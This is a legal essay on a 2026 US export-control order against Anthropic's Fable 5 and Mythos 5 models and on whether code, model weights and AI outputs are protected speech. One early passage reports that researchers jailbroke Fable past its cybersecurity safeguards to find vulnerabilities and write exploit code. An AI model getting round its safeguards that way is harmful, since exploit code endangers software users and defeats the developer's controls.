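The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the exclusion gave Anthropic a plausible defence because so many people were using its model. Users received answers, not the model itself, so the defence seems doubtful unless Commerce maintains that giving people access to a model releases it to them. On that theory, Anthropic had already released Fable to a very large public. Commerce could reply that subscribers were not free to pass the model on. But they could not pass it on because they never had it, which undermines the claim that Anthropic released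 it to them.

BIS first tried to control model weights in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Because the rule depended on computing power, officials didn't have to judge what a model might tell its users. It covered the weights themselves but not ordinary use of a model through an API.

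In May 2025 Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, BIS had no working rule on model weights when it decided to act against Anthropic a year later.

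### The order against Fable and Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable was a version of Mythos that the company had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They used it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. The firm represented a company suing the government over the order, so its account is not neutral.

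The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

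At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, until further notice, to obtain a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

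This was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking. BIS has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security called the June letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world, including those living in the United States. The EAR does not define US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons.

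Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick partly relented. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. The licence requirement for Fable 5 remained. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce had assessed the "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong users,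 and that Lutnick had found the safeguards appropriate. On the same day OpenAI, at the government's request, released its newest model only to a small group of approved partners. Commerce had sent OpenAI no public order, so a court had nothing to review.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. His letter listed Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that it said blocked the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contained no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

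### The legal grounds for the order

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits the order well. The military intelligence rule concerns named countries, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Russian spy. Officials could say that a spy can pose as a Canadian, but the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown does find public evidence of a risk in the models' reported hacking abilities, but still calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented.

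On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House questioned the other provision. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires before officials identify an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted. If they did, the order would do little to keep that capability from foreign intelligence services.

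### Is using a model an export?

Even a well-founded control on a model would reach its ordinary users only if using the model counts as an export. Rozenshtein considers three things Commerce might be controlling: the weights, dangerous answers, and any access to the running model.

Export control law fits the weights best. Sending them to another country is plainly an export. Letting a foreign employee work with them in California may be a "deemed export", because the EAR treats the release of technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But API users never receive the weights, so this theory would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers but not its foreign customers. Rozenshtein warns that applying it might exclude some of the people needed to fix the security problem.

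The answers do reach foreign users, so Commerce could call them exports without stretching the term, but it would also have to show that an answer is "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use something else that the EAR controls. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify if it related to controlled hacking software, but a translated restaurant menu would not. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves without identifying any controlled items that their answers would help to make. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The order's legality would then depend partly on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

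Commerce's broadest theory, that access to the model is itself an export, contradicts BIS's past positions. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

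Commerce's best reply is that a foreign lab could train its own model on Fable's answers, a process called distillation, and so acquire part of what the weights contain without seeing them. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary programs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code, the machine-readable version of a program, to something like its source code. Yet the EAR does not treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as a deemed export. If handing over the whole working program does not count as releasing its source code, answering questions about tax law should not count as releasing a model's weights.

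That comparison is persuasive for ordinary users but less so for a lab that sends millions of prompts to copy a model. Commerce could write a rule against large-scale extraction without claiming that every subscriber receives an export, but Lutnick's letter did not distinguish extraction from ordinary use.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Mayer Brown treats the pending bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power. Courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, because members may vote for a bill just to remove doubt. BIS's published opinions are stronger evidence. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling also supports the challengers, because the majority treated the long period in which no one had claimed a power as evidence that it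 did not exist. The challengers seem to have had the better argument on API access, especially for foreigners living in the United States.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, although it was already suing the Department of War over a separate supply-chain designation. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order on June 23 in federal court in Washington. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It asked a judge to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. According to The Next Web, it called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

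Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports. It also alleged that the order exceeded ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). In paragraphs 80 to 84 of its complaint, Legion argued that Fable and its outputs are informational materials, the Harvard Law Review essay notes.

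Although the order did not rely on IEEPA, section 4813(b) makes IEEPA's limits relevant to it. If the exception protects Fable or its answers from the president's emergency powers, ECRA does not let Commerce control their export either.

Legion also had a procedural reason to look for such a limit. ECRA exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including that act's rules on judicial review. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington applied the exemption to a Chinese textile company that Commerce had placed on the Entity List, so the company could win only by showing that officials had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. That decision binds the court where Legion sued, and it would have made it hard for Legion to argue that Commerce had ignored a milder alternative, an argument that helped TikTok against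 an IEEPA order. A provision that ECRA "may not be used" to control certain items is the kind of limit that *Changji Esquel* requires.

Legion would still have had difficulty using the provision. To convince a judge that Commerce had clearly violated it, Legion would have had to show that a model or its answers are information and that export controls no longer remove them from the exception. A judge might have agreed on both points and still decided that the violation was not clear enough.

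Commerce's theory would have helped with the first question. To apply the deemed-export rule to a model, Commerce had to treat it as technology or source code, and ECRA defines technology as information. Government lawyers could hardly call Fable "information" when defending the order and then deny that it was "any information" under the exception. They could argue that the word has different meanings in the two laws, or they could classify the running model as object code. But the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, so that classification would lose them their claim over foreign users inside the United States.

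Legion's developers also had an advantage over a customer whom OFAC cuts off. The "fully created" rule, the main obstacle to protecting AI answers, is in OFAC's sanctions regulations, not the EAR, so Commerce would have had to persuade the court that the statute itself excludes material that does not yet exist. *Amirnazmi* does not bind judges in Washington.

No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case once foreign users could reach the models again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Legion had got back what it was suing for, so a court would probably have dismissed the case as moot. The outcome is therefore not evidence for either side's reading of the exception. An is-informed letter can cause harm within days and cease to apply before a court decides whether it was lawful.

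### What listing a model would allow

A more careful administration could place advanced models on the public control list before using IEEPA. Mayer Brown suggests BIS might identify the technical features that concern it and use category 0Y521, a temporary place on the list for newly controlled items. A public entry with a stated threshold would be easier to defend than a letter to one company and would make it clearer what officials had "controlled for export".

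If the exception's reference to export controls still has effect, listing model weights on national security grounds would probably end the exception's protection for exporting them. The president could then use IEEPA to block those exports and to take steps that ECRA doesn't authorize, such as stopping payments and freezing a foreign partner's property. The order would still require a declared emergency and a foreign interest in the model. If the reference no longer has effect, the listing would have no effect under IEEPA and might violate section 4813(b).

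A listing would remove protection only from the items it covers. An entry for weights would not cover a model's answers, so the exception would still apply to a ban on API access, insofar as the answers are information. BIS could also list particular kinds of answers, such as working attack code, but most of what a model writes has no connection to any controlled item. Under the present regulations, an entry for weights would not cover open weights either. Published weights are outside the EAR, so an exporter could argue that they are not "controlled for export".

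Imports would keep whatever protection they have, so listing a Chinese model under ECRA would not help the president use IEEPA to stop Americans from downloading it.

Domestic use is outside the exception's last sentence for a different reason. When an American in Ohio uses an American model on a server in Virginia, nothing crosses a border and no foreigner receives anything, so there is no export to control. Lutnick's letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, who lost access to Fable in June because the company could not separate them from foreign users. A provider that could verify its users' status could have kept serving citizens and permanent residents under the same order.

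Export controls could still disrupt work inside an American lab through the deemed-export rule. If BIS listed a model's weights, the lab would need licences before many of its foreign researchers could work with the weights. A lab that depends on those researchers might have to delay a training run even though no official had prohibited it.

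## When have courts treated computer code as speech?

A company fighting a halt order would rely on the First Amendment as well as the informational-materials exception. Software developers who make a First Amendment argument often start from the phrase "code is speech", which comes from 1990s lawsuits over export controls on encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented the plaintiff in the best known of those lawsuits, used the phrase again in 2026 against the controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

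Four federal appeals courts have said that the First Amendment can cover code, but one later withdrew its opinion, and another sent the case back without deciding whether the government's rule was lawful. The other two ruled against the people who wanted to distribute the code.

### An encryption program and an export licence

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he devised Snuffle, a method of encrypting messages. He described it in an academic paper and two short programs in C, and later wrote English instructions that translated the programs almost word for word. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to export the paper, the programs or the instructions. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

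In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, held that source code is speech because she saw no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. She then struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint. President Clinton moved civilian encryption controls to the Commerce Department that December, and in 1997 Patel struck down Commerce's version too. She had also described object code as a protected language. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) calls this a mistake.

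A Ninth Circuit panel upheld her judgment 2–1 in May 1999, on narrower grounds. Judge Betty Fletcher, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), relied on how people in Bernstein's field used source code. A computer cannot run source code until another program translates it into object code, and programmers write it partly for each other. Cryptographers said in sworn statements that they used source code to set out their methods precisely and to let colleagues test them. Fletcher compared this to how mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs.

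Snuffle was an unusually good example of code as speech. It filled fewer than four printed pages, and the version Bernstein submitted could not encrypt anything because it lacked a component it needed to run. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which are common programs that convert data into a fixed-length value. Bernstein wrote Snuffle to make the political point that this distinction was absurd, since anyone could turn a hash function into an encryption system.

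The government did not seriously dispute that cryptographers express ideas in source code, but argued that its rules targeted only what the code could make a computer do. Fletcher replied that this would let "one drop of 'direct functionality'" cancel the protection that expression otherwise has. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said this should not give officials the power to license what people say.

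But Bernstein's win also depended on the kind of rule he was challenging. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. Fletcher held that a licensing scheme with so much discretion and so few safeguards is an unlawful prior restraint on scientific expression, whatever the government's purpose. She did not decide whether the rules were content-based or content-neutral. The government did not claim that publishing Snuffle would cause the kind of direct and immediate harm to national security that can justify a prior restraint.

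It also made no difference that the rules applied only to exports. The right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak, not a foreigner's right to listen, and posting code online counted as an export even if most readers were American.

Fletcher expressed no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not include any and neither side had offered evidence that cryptographers use it to communicate. She added that much software is surely not expressive. The remedy still covered more than source code. Commerce had written its rules on source code, object code and other encryption products as one connected text, so the panel refused to edit them line by line. It left in place Patel's order, which protected Bernstein's publication of all these products.

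Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He agreed that academics sometimes express ideas in source code, but thought it was mainly a tool that most people obtain to build encryption machines. He believed Bernstein could challenge the rules as applied to his own academic work, but could not have them struck down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright, who joined Fletcher to make the majority, said Nelson's point about function was valid and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

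The Supreme Court has never treated computer code as speech. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Procter Hug announced in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* that a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges had voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and he withdrew the original panel's opinion. The Commerce Department amended its encryption rules early the next year, and the rehearing never took place because the dispute had become moot. A withdrawn opinion is not precedent, even in the court that issued it, and Judge Patel's trial court rulings do not bind other judges. Lawyers can still quote Judge Fletcher's reasoning, and judges can adopt it if they find it persuasive.

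### A law professor's website

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he submitted were on its control list. He could send the printed first chapter of his textbook abroad without a licence, but not an electronic copy containing the controlled code. The trial judge, James Gwin, ruled for the government because he considered encryption source code "inherently functional".

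In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*. Chief Judge Boyce Martin wrote that programmers communicate through source code just as musicians communicate through scores, which most people cannot read. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming. Under the opinion, a judge should consider the code's function later, when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

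Martin sent the case back to the trial court for that weighing, because the evidence did not settle whether national security or free speech should prevail and Commerce had just changed the rules. He accepted that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, but noted that under intermediate scrutiny the government would have to prove that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them. *Junger* therefore requires the government to justify restrictions on source code, but it gives no example of a restriction that fails.

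Orin Kerr, a legal scholar, argued in *Are We Overprotecting Code?* (2000) that Martin's reasoning would treat almost everything as speech, because people can learn about almost any object or act by examining it. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Kerr imagined an inventor who wants to explain a new padlock. The best way is to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, so by Martin's logic the padlock would be an expressive means of exchanging ideas about padlocks. Robbing a bank would likewise count as speech, because it is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob a bank.

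Kerr's objection works well against the sentence in which Martin stated his holding, but less well against Fletcher's opinion. Fletcher had evidence that cryptographers wrote to each other in source code, whereas locksmiths do not usually communicate through padlocks. A defender of *Junger* could also say that calling a computer virus speech at the outset does little harm, because the government can easily justify banning it. But officials would then have to justify every restriction on software in court, including those on programs that nobody has ever used to express anything.

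### A program that unlocked DVDs

The next major case concerned DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. Film studios had encrypted the discs so that only licensed players could show them. Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS on his website. The studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans distributing technology designed mainly to get around such protections.

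Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to take DeCSS down while the case continued. Corley complied, but he kept linking to other sites that carried it and called this "electronic civil disobedience". After a trial, Kaplan permanently barred him from posting DeCSS or linking to sites that carried it. In 2001, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld the order in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*.

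The judges first agreed with Corley that code can be speech. They reasoned that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, just as a book in Sanskrit is still a book to someone who cannot read it. Experienced programmers can read even object code. Instructions are still speech when following them requires a machine, just as a recipe is still speech when it requires an oven.

The court rejected Corley's argument that DeCSS should be treated exactly like a recipe. A recipe produces nothing until a person reads it, understands it and decides to cook, but code can produce its result after a single click by someone who understands none of it. The judges concluded that a program combines speech with a nonspeech element, its capacity to operate a computer.

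DeCSS did no harm until somebody ran it, and the law usually blames the person who does the harm, not the person who published the means. The judges met this objection to their reasoning with Kaplan's answer, which was based on how software spreads. A pirate who printed books needed a press, and the copyright owner could trace the copies back to it. Everyone who received DeCSS could copy films perfectly and pass on perfect copies of the program, so Kaplan thought it safe to assume that people would use it once it was out. This linked publication to harm closely enough for a court to take the program's function into account.

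The judges classified the ban on DeCSS as content-neutral because Congress had banned the program for unlocking DVDs, a reason that would apply even if humans could learn nothing from the code. They compared this to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would still be neutral if some of the keys had slogans on them. Because the ban was content-neutral, they applied intermediate scrutiny. Preventing unauthorised access to films was a substantial interest, and Corley had not suggested any way to stop instant worldwide distribution while restricting less speech. The government did not have to choose the least restrictive method available, so it did not have to limit itself to suing the people who copied films.

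Kaplan had been more cautious about restricting links, though Corley lost on that issue too. A strict ban would have made website owners afraid to link to any page that might contain DeCSS and cut readers off from everything else on those pages. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for a link knew the program was on the linked page, knew that offering it was unlawful, and linked to it to spread it.

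DeCSS was already widely available online by the time of the trial, but Kaplan still banned Corley from distributing it. *Corley* therefore gives a developer no basis to assume that a court would refuse to act just because others had already copied a file.

### Why *Corley* came out differently from *Bernstein*

Fletcher had rejected the argument that the government could avoid the First Amendment by aiming at code's function. Two years later, the Second Circuit took a fairly close position: it still applied the First Amendment to DeCSS, but held that a law aimed at function faces a milder test. Fletcher never reached that test, because she was reviewing a licensing scheme and considered the government's purpose irrelevant. Corley, by contrast, did not need an official's permission to publish. Congress had defined what was illegal, and the studios had to prove their case to a judge.

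The programs also differed. Bernstein's could not encrypt a message, while Corley's opened DVDs for anyone who downloaded it.

The Second Circuit also had to account for *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*, a decision it had issued a year earlier. The defendants sold software called Recurrence, which told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. They advised customers to follow its signals "with no second-guessing". The court held that the government could require the sellers to register as trading advisers, because customers who obeyed the signals mechanically were not considering anyone's ideas. It conceded that the same signals might have been speech to a customer who treated them as advice.

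The *Corley* court drew on *Vartuli* to distinguish code by its audience. It said the First Amendment never protects what a programmer communicates to a computer and does not necessarily protect what the programmer communicates to the program's users. What one programmer communicates to another through code can be speech, and the court found that the DeCSS code qualified.

### Files for printing guns

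Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making guns with a 3D printer. It first sued the State Department, which treated posting the files as an arms export. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit declined to suspend the department's restrictions during the lawsuit, but it did not decide whether the files were speech. The two sides settled in 2018.

*Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026) recounts how the dispute then moved to New Jersey. The state's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files for residents. In November 2018 the legislature made it a crime to give anyone in the state, except licensed gun manufacturers, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a firearm. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group whose members wanted the files, sued.

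On February 12, 2026, a unanimous Third Circuit panel ruled against the plaintiffs in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The panel included Anthony Scirica, who wrote *Amirnazmi*, the decision on software sold to Iran. Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion distinguished First Amendment coverage from protection. If the amendment covers something, a court must examine the government's reasons for restricting it, but the speaker may still lose. Krause held that the amendment can cover code, but that judges may not assume it does. Anyone challenging a restriction must show that the particular use of code it burdens communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent".

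To apply this test, a judge considers the code's technical form, such as whether it is source or object code, how people actually use it, who is communicating with whom, whether the code is meant to perform a function or express an idea, and what, if anything, it communicates. Krause did not say how much weight each consideration carries.

She did not have to, because Defense Distributed had supplied too few facts to apply the test. Its complaint listed many types of file without explaining which ones a printer could use or what ideas they conveyed. Some, such as text files about federal gun laws, were not illegal under the New Jersey statute. The company asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", and it had declined the trial judge's invitation to add details. The ruling leaves open whether files for printing guns are speech, and a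 plaintiff with better evidence could still show that some are.

Krause disagreed with *Junger*. She thought Martin had relied on the mere possibility that someone might use source code expressively, and she rejected his comparison with musical scores because a score has no purely functional use. She adopted Kerr's examples of the bank robbery and a kick in the shins. If all code were speech, she added, laws against ransomware would be suspect, and so would lawsuits against manufacturers over defective software in their products.

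The company had also argued that its files were "information" and that the Supreme Court treats the spread of information as speech. Krause read the Court's cases more narrowly. She compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as products, like a compass, even though they convey information.

Government lawyers could cite that passage to support the Justice Department's 2025 definition of informational materials, which covers only expressive material. But Krause was interpreting the Constitution, and Congress wrote "any information" into IEEPA. If her reasoning is right, the statutory exception may cover some files that the First Amendment does not, so the two arguments may not be interchangeable.

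The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In August the company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take it (Blackman and Flores, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). They argue that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a court should consider the code's function. Under *Junger*, a judge considers function only after deciding that code is speech, when the government must already defend its rule. Krause's test lets a judge end the case because of the code's function before the government has to defend its rule.

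That disagreement is real, but it may not have decided this case. *Junger* was about source code, and Krause doubted that design files for a printer fit neatly into either category of code. The petition makes a good factual point that the files do not run by themselves. Making a gun from one takes other software, a printer, materials and some human judgement, so a design file is closer to a blueprint than DeCSS was.

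New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court asked for a response on September 24 and the state filed its opposition on November 25. The petition was still pending in early December. The Court usually asks for a response before taking a case, but it also denies many petitions after receiving a response.

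### Which facts moved the courts

Evidence that people read the code helped the most. Bernstein had statements from working cryptographers, which the government offered nothing to contradict. Defense Distributed only asserted that its files were valuable. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) described Krause's decision as improving technology companies' chances because it confirmed that code can be speech. The decision helps only companies that can prove who reads their code and what they learn from it.

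Bernstein and Junger could prove that more easily because they had an academic purpose, but no court has required one. Corley was a magazine publisher, and the Second Circuit still accepted that DeCSS had an element of speech. He lost despite his purpose because the law he had broken was aimed at the program's function.

Courts have treated publication as a reason both to protect code and to restrict it. Publication made Bernstein's code more like a scientific article, and the government's rules were unlawful because they required a licence before publication. The Second Circuit considered a ban necessary because publication was instant and worldwide. The cases differed largely in what recipients could do with the file as soon as they had it. The more a program does without anyone having to understand it, the more readily judges have let the government restrict it. Judge Failla drew a similar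 distinction in the Tornado Cash prosecution.

The design of the government's rule mattered as much as the code. Bernstein faced officials with almost unlimited discretion, while Corley had broken a ban whose terms Congress had set. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic looks more like the rules in *Bernstein* because it required a licence but gave no criteria for getting one. Anthropic would still have had to show that the letter restricted expression.

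The result could also depend on where a company sues. A trial judge in Ohio must accept that source code is speech and then examine the government's reasons. In New Jersey, the company would first have to prove that its code expresses something. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters and where *Bernstein* was decided, judges can follow either approach because that opinion was withdrawn.

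## Does the First Amendment protect model weights and AI outputs?

Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than outputs because they rarely carry ideas from one person to another. Bernstein had a strong case because cryptographers read each other's source code, but nobody writes a model's weights by hand or reads them to learn what a colleague thinks. Outputs are in ordinary language. Nobody decides in advance how the model will answer a particular user, but Americans' constitutional right to receive information may cover outputs even if no person counts as the speaker.

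### Weights that nobody can read

Rozenshtein argues that the First Amendment gives no general right to distribute model weights. He prints a toy model's source code beside its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer cannot tell what the weights mean, and a real model has billions of them. People share weights so that a computer can run the model, not to explain something. Rozenshtein accepts that no clear line separates speech from non-speech, but he places weights comfortably on the non-speech side. He does not extend this argument to the research papers and source code that went into the model.

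Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, draws the same boundary between a model's algorithms and its weights. Engineers write the algorithms for training and running a model in languages such as Python, discuss them with each other and learn them in graduate courses, so the First Amendment probably protects those algorithms. It may not protect weights, because nobody discusses them number by number. On this view, an order that stopped a lab from publishing its training method would need a constitutional justification, while an order covering only the finished weights might not. Mark wrote the paper as a research fellow under Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which describes it as a starting point for future work.

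Trevino and Nikolich (2026) go a little further in *Securing the Weights*, a conference presentation from April 2026. They call the sharing of weights conduct rather than speech, because people do not use weights as a medium of communication. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that someone might steal or misuse. That is true but proves little, since an unpublished novel is also worth stealing and is still speech.

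The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, took the other side in comments to the Commerce Department. CDT (2024) conceded that weights are not code and that people cannot understand them directly, and that this might matter because the judges in the encryption and DVD cases had stressed that some programmers could read the code. But it called weights "arguably more expressive than encryption software code" because they capture the characteristics of a huge body of human language or images, and because a user can in a sense read them by running the model to produce text or pictures.

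Two days earlier, CDT and Mozilla had led a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), which warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Rozenshtein quotes this passage and disputes it.

CDT's argument that weights derive from human writing is weak, because a phone's autocorrect does too, and installing it on someone's phone communicates nothing to them. Its argument that weights produce expressive material is stronger, though it mainly helps the people who want to read the text. Printing presses also produce expressive material, and courts would be suspicious of a law that banned them because of what they print, but courts would not need to call the press itself a message.

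Scientific data is a harder case for Rozenshtein, because raw seismograph readings are as unreadable as weights, yet the First Amendment may well protect a geologist who publishes them. He answers that people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. That fairly describes most downloads, but some researchers study weights as data. A university group that posts weights with a paper so that others can check its findings could more easily offer the proof of expression that *Defense Distributed* requires than a company releasing a commercial product could. The group might win only the right to publish its own work, which is all the dissenting judge in *Bernstein* would have allowed.

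Rozenshtein also makes an exception for people who post weights to protest AI regulation, because the act of posting expresses a message. The government could still stop the posting if its rule survived intermediate scrutiny, as the ban on burning draft cards did, so a developer would gain little by presenting a product launch as a protest.

### What the video game comparison proves

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. It reasoned that games communicate ideas, as books and films do. Players receive a game as object code, which almost nobody reads. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a game even if its object code is not protected speech, and he concedes that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights for the same reason. Such a claim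 would depend on whether the restriction stops people from using the model.

He expected this exception to be narrow because most people use closed models or reach a model through the cloud, so they do not need the weights. That was reasonable in 2024, when the debate was about open weights. It is less convincing since June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off cloud access to Fable and Mythos. If a halt order covers both a model's weights and its API, officials cannot defend restricting one by saying that people can still use the other.

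Cloud access is also an imperfect substitute. In interviews with businesses that build on AI models, CDT heard complaints that providers of closed models often change their APIs, versions and terms of service. Some businesses also found that built-in safeguards made it harder to test their own applications.

The government could reply that other models remain available. The strength of that reply depends on whether a model is more like a novel or a loudspeaker. Officials may not ban one novel just because others are available, but they have more freedom to ban one kind of loudspeaker if people can still make themselves heard. A language model resembles both in some ways, and courts have not decided which comparison should prevail.

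Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, rejects the comparison with video games. He is a law professor who advises the Center for AI Safety, a group concerned with catastrophic risks. In his example, *Papers, Please*, the player is a border guard in a totalitarian state. The designer may leave some encounters to chance, but even those must fit the game's fictional country and not make dictatorship look humane. The developer of a language model wants almost the opposite, a system that can produce text on any subject. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have no message. Nobody at Anthropic would consider it a fault if Claude named Paul as its favourite Beatle, even if everyone there preferred George.

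This shows that a developer resembles a game designer less than the industry might like, but it is less damaging to the user's claim. A farmer who asks about rootworms has the same interest in the answer whether or not an engineer wanted to tell her. The answer also doesn't have to be profound to be protected. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that courts have protected recipes, instruction manuals and the prices of prescription drugs.

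### Whose speech is an AI answer?

Salib considers each possible speaker and rules them all out. The user asks a question to get something she had not already thought of, so the answer is not her speech. The model has no speech rights, because the Constitution protects the speech of people in the United States and of American citizens abroad. Corporations have speech rights because the people in them do, so if no person is speaking through the model, the company isn't either.

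Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue instead, in *Intentionally Unintentional*, that a model's outputs are not speech at all because it predicts plausible text without intending to communicate anything. They cite a federal appeals court that refused in 1983 to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat. Salib thinks it is a mistake to rely so heavily on what happens inside a model. He points to evidence that language models form general concepts and apply them to new problems, and he doubts that anyone can be sure what they lack. His own argument depends only on models having no constitutional rights.

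Atkinson and colleagues limit their claim to general-purpose models. They accept that an output may be speech when the developer directs the model to produce a particular message. They add that a minor filter is not enough, because developers could then turn any output into protected speech with almost no effort.

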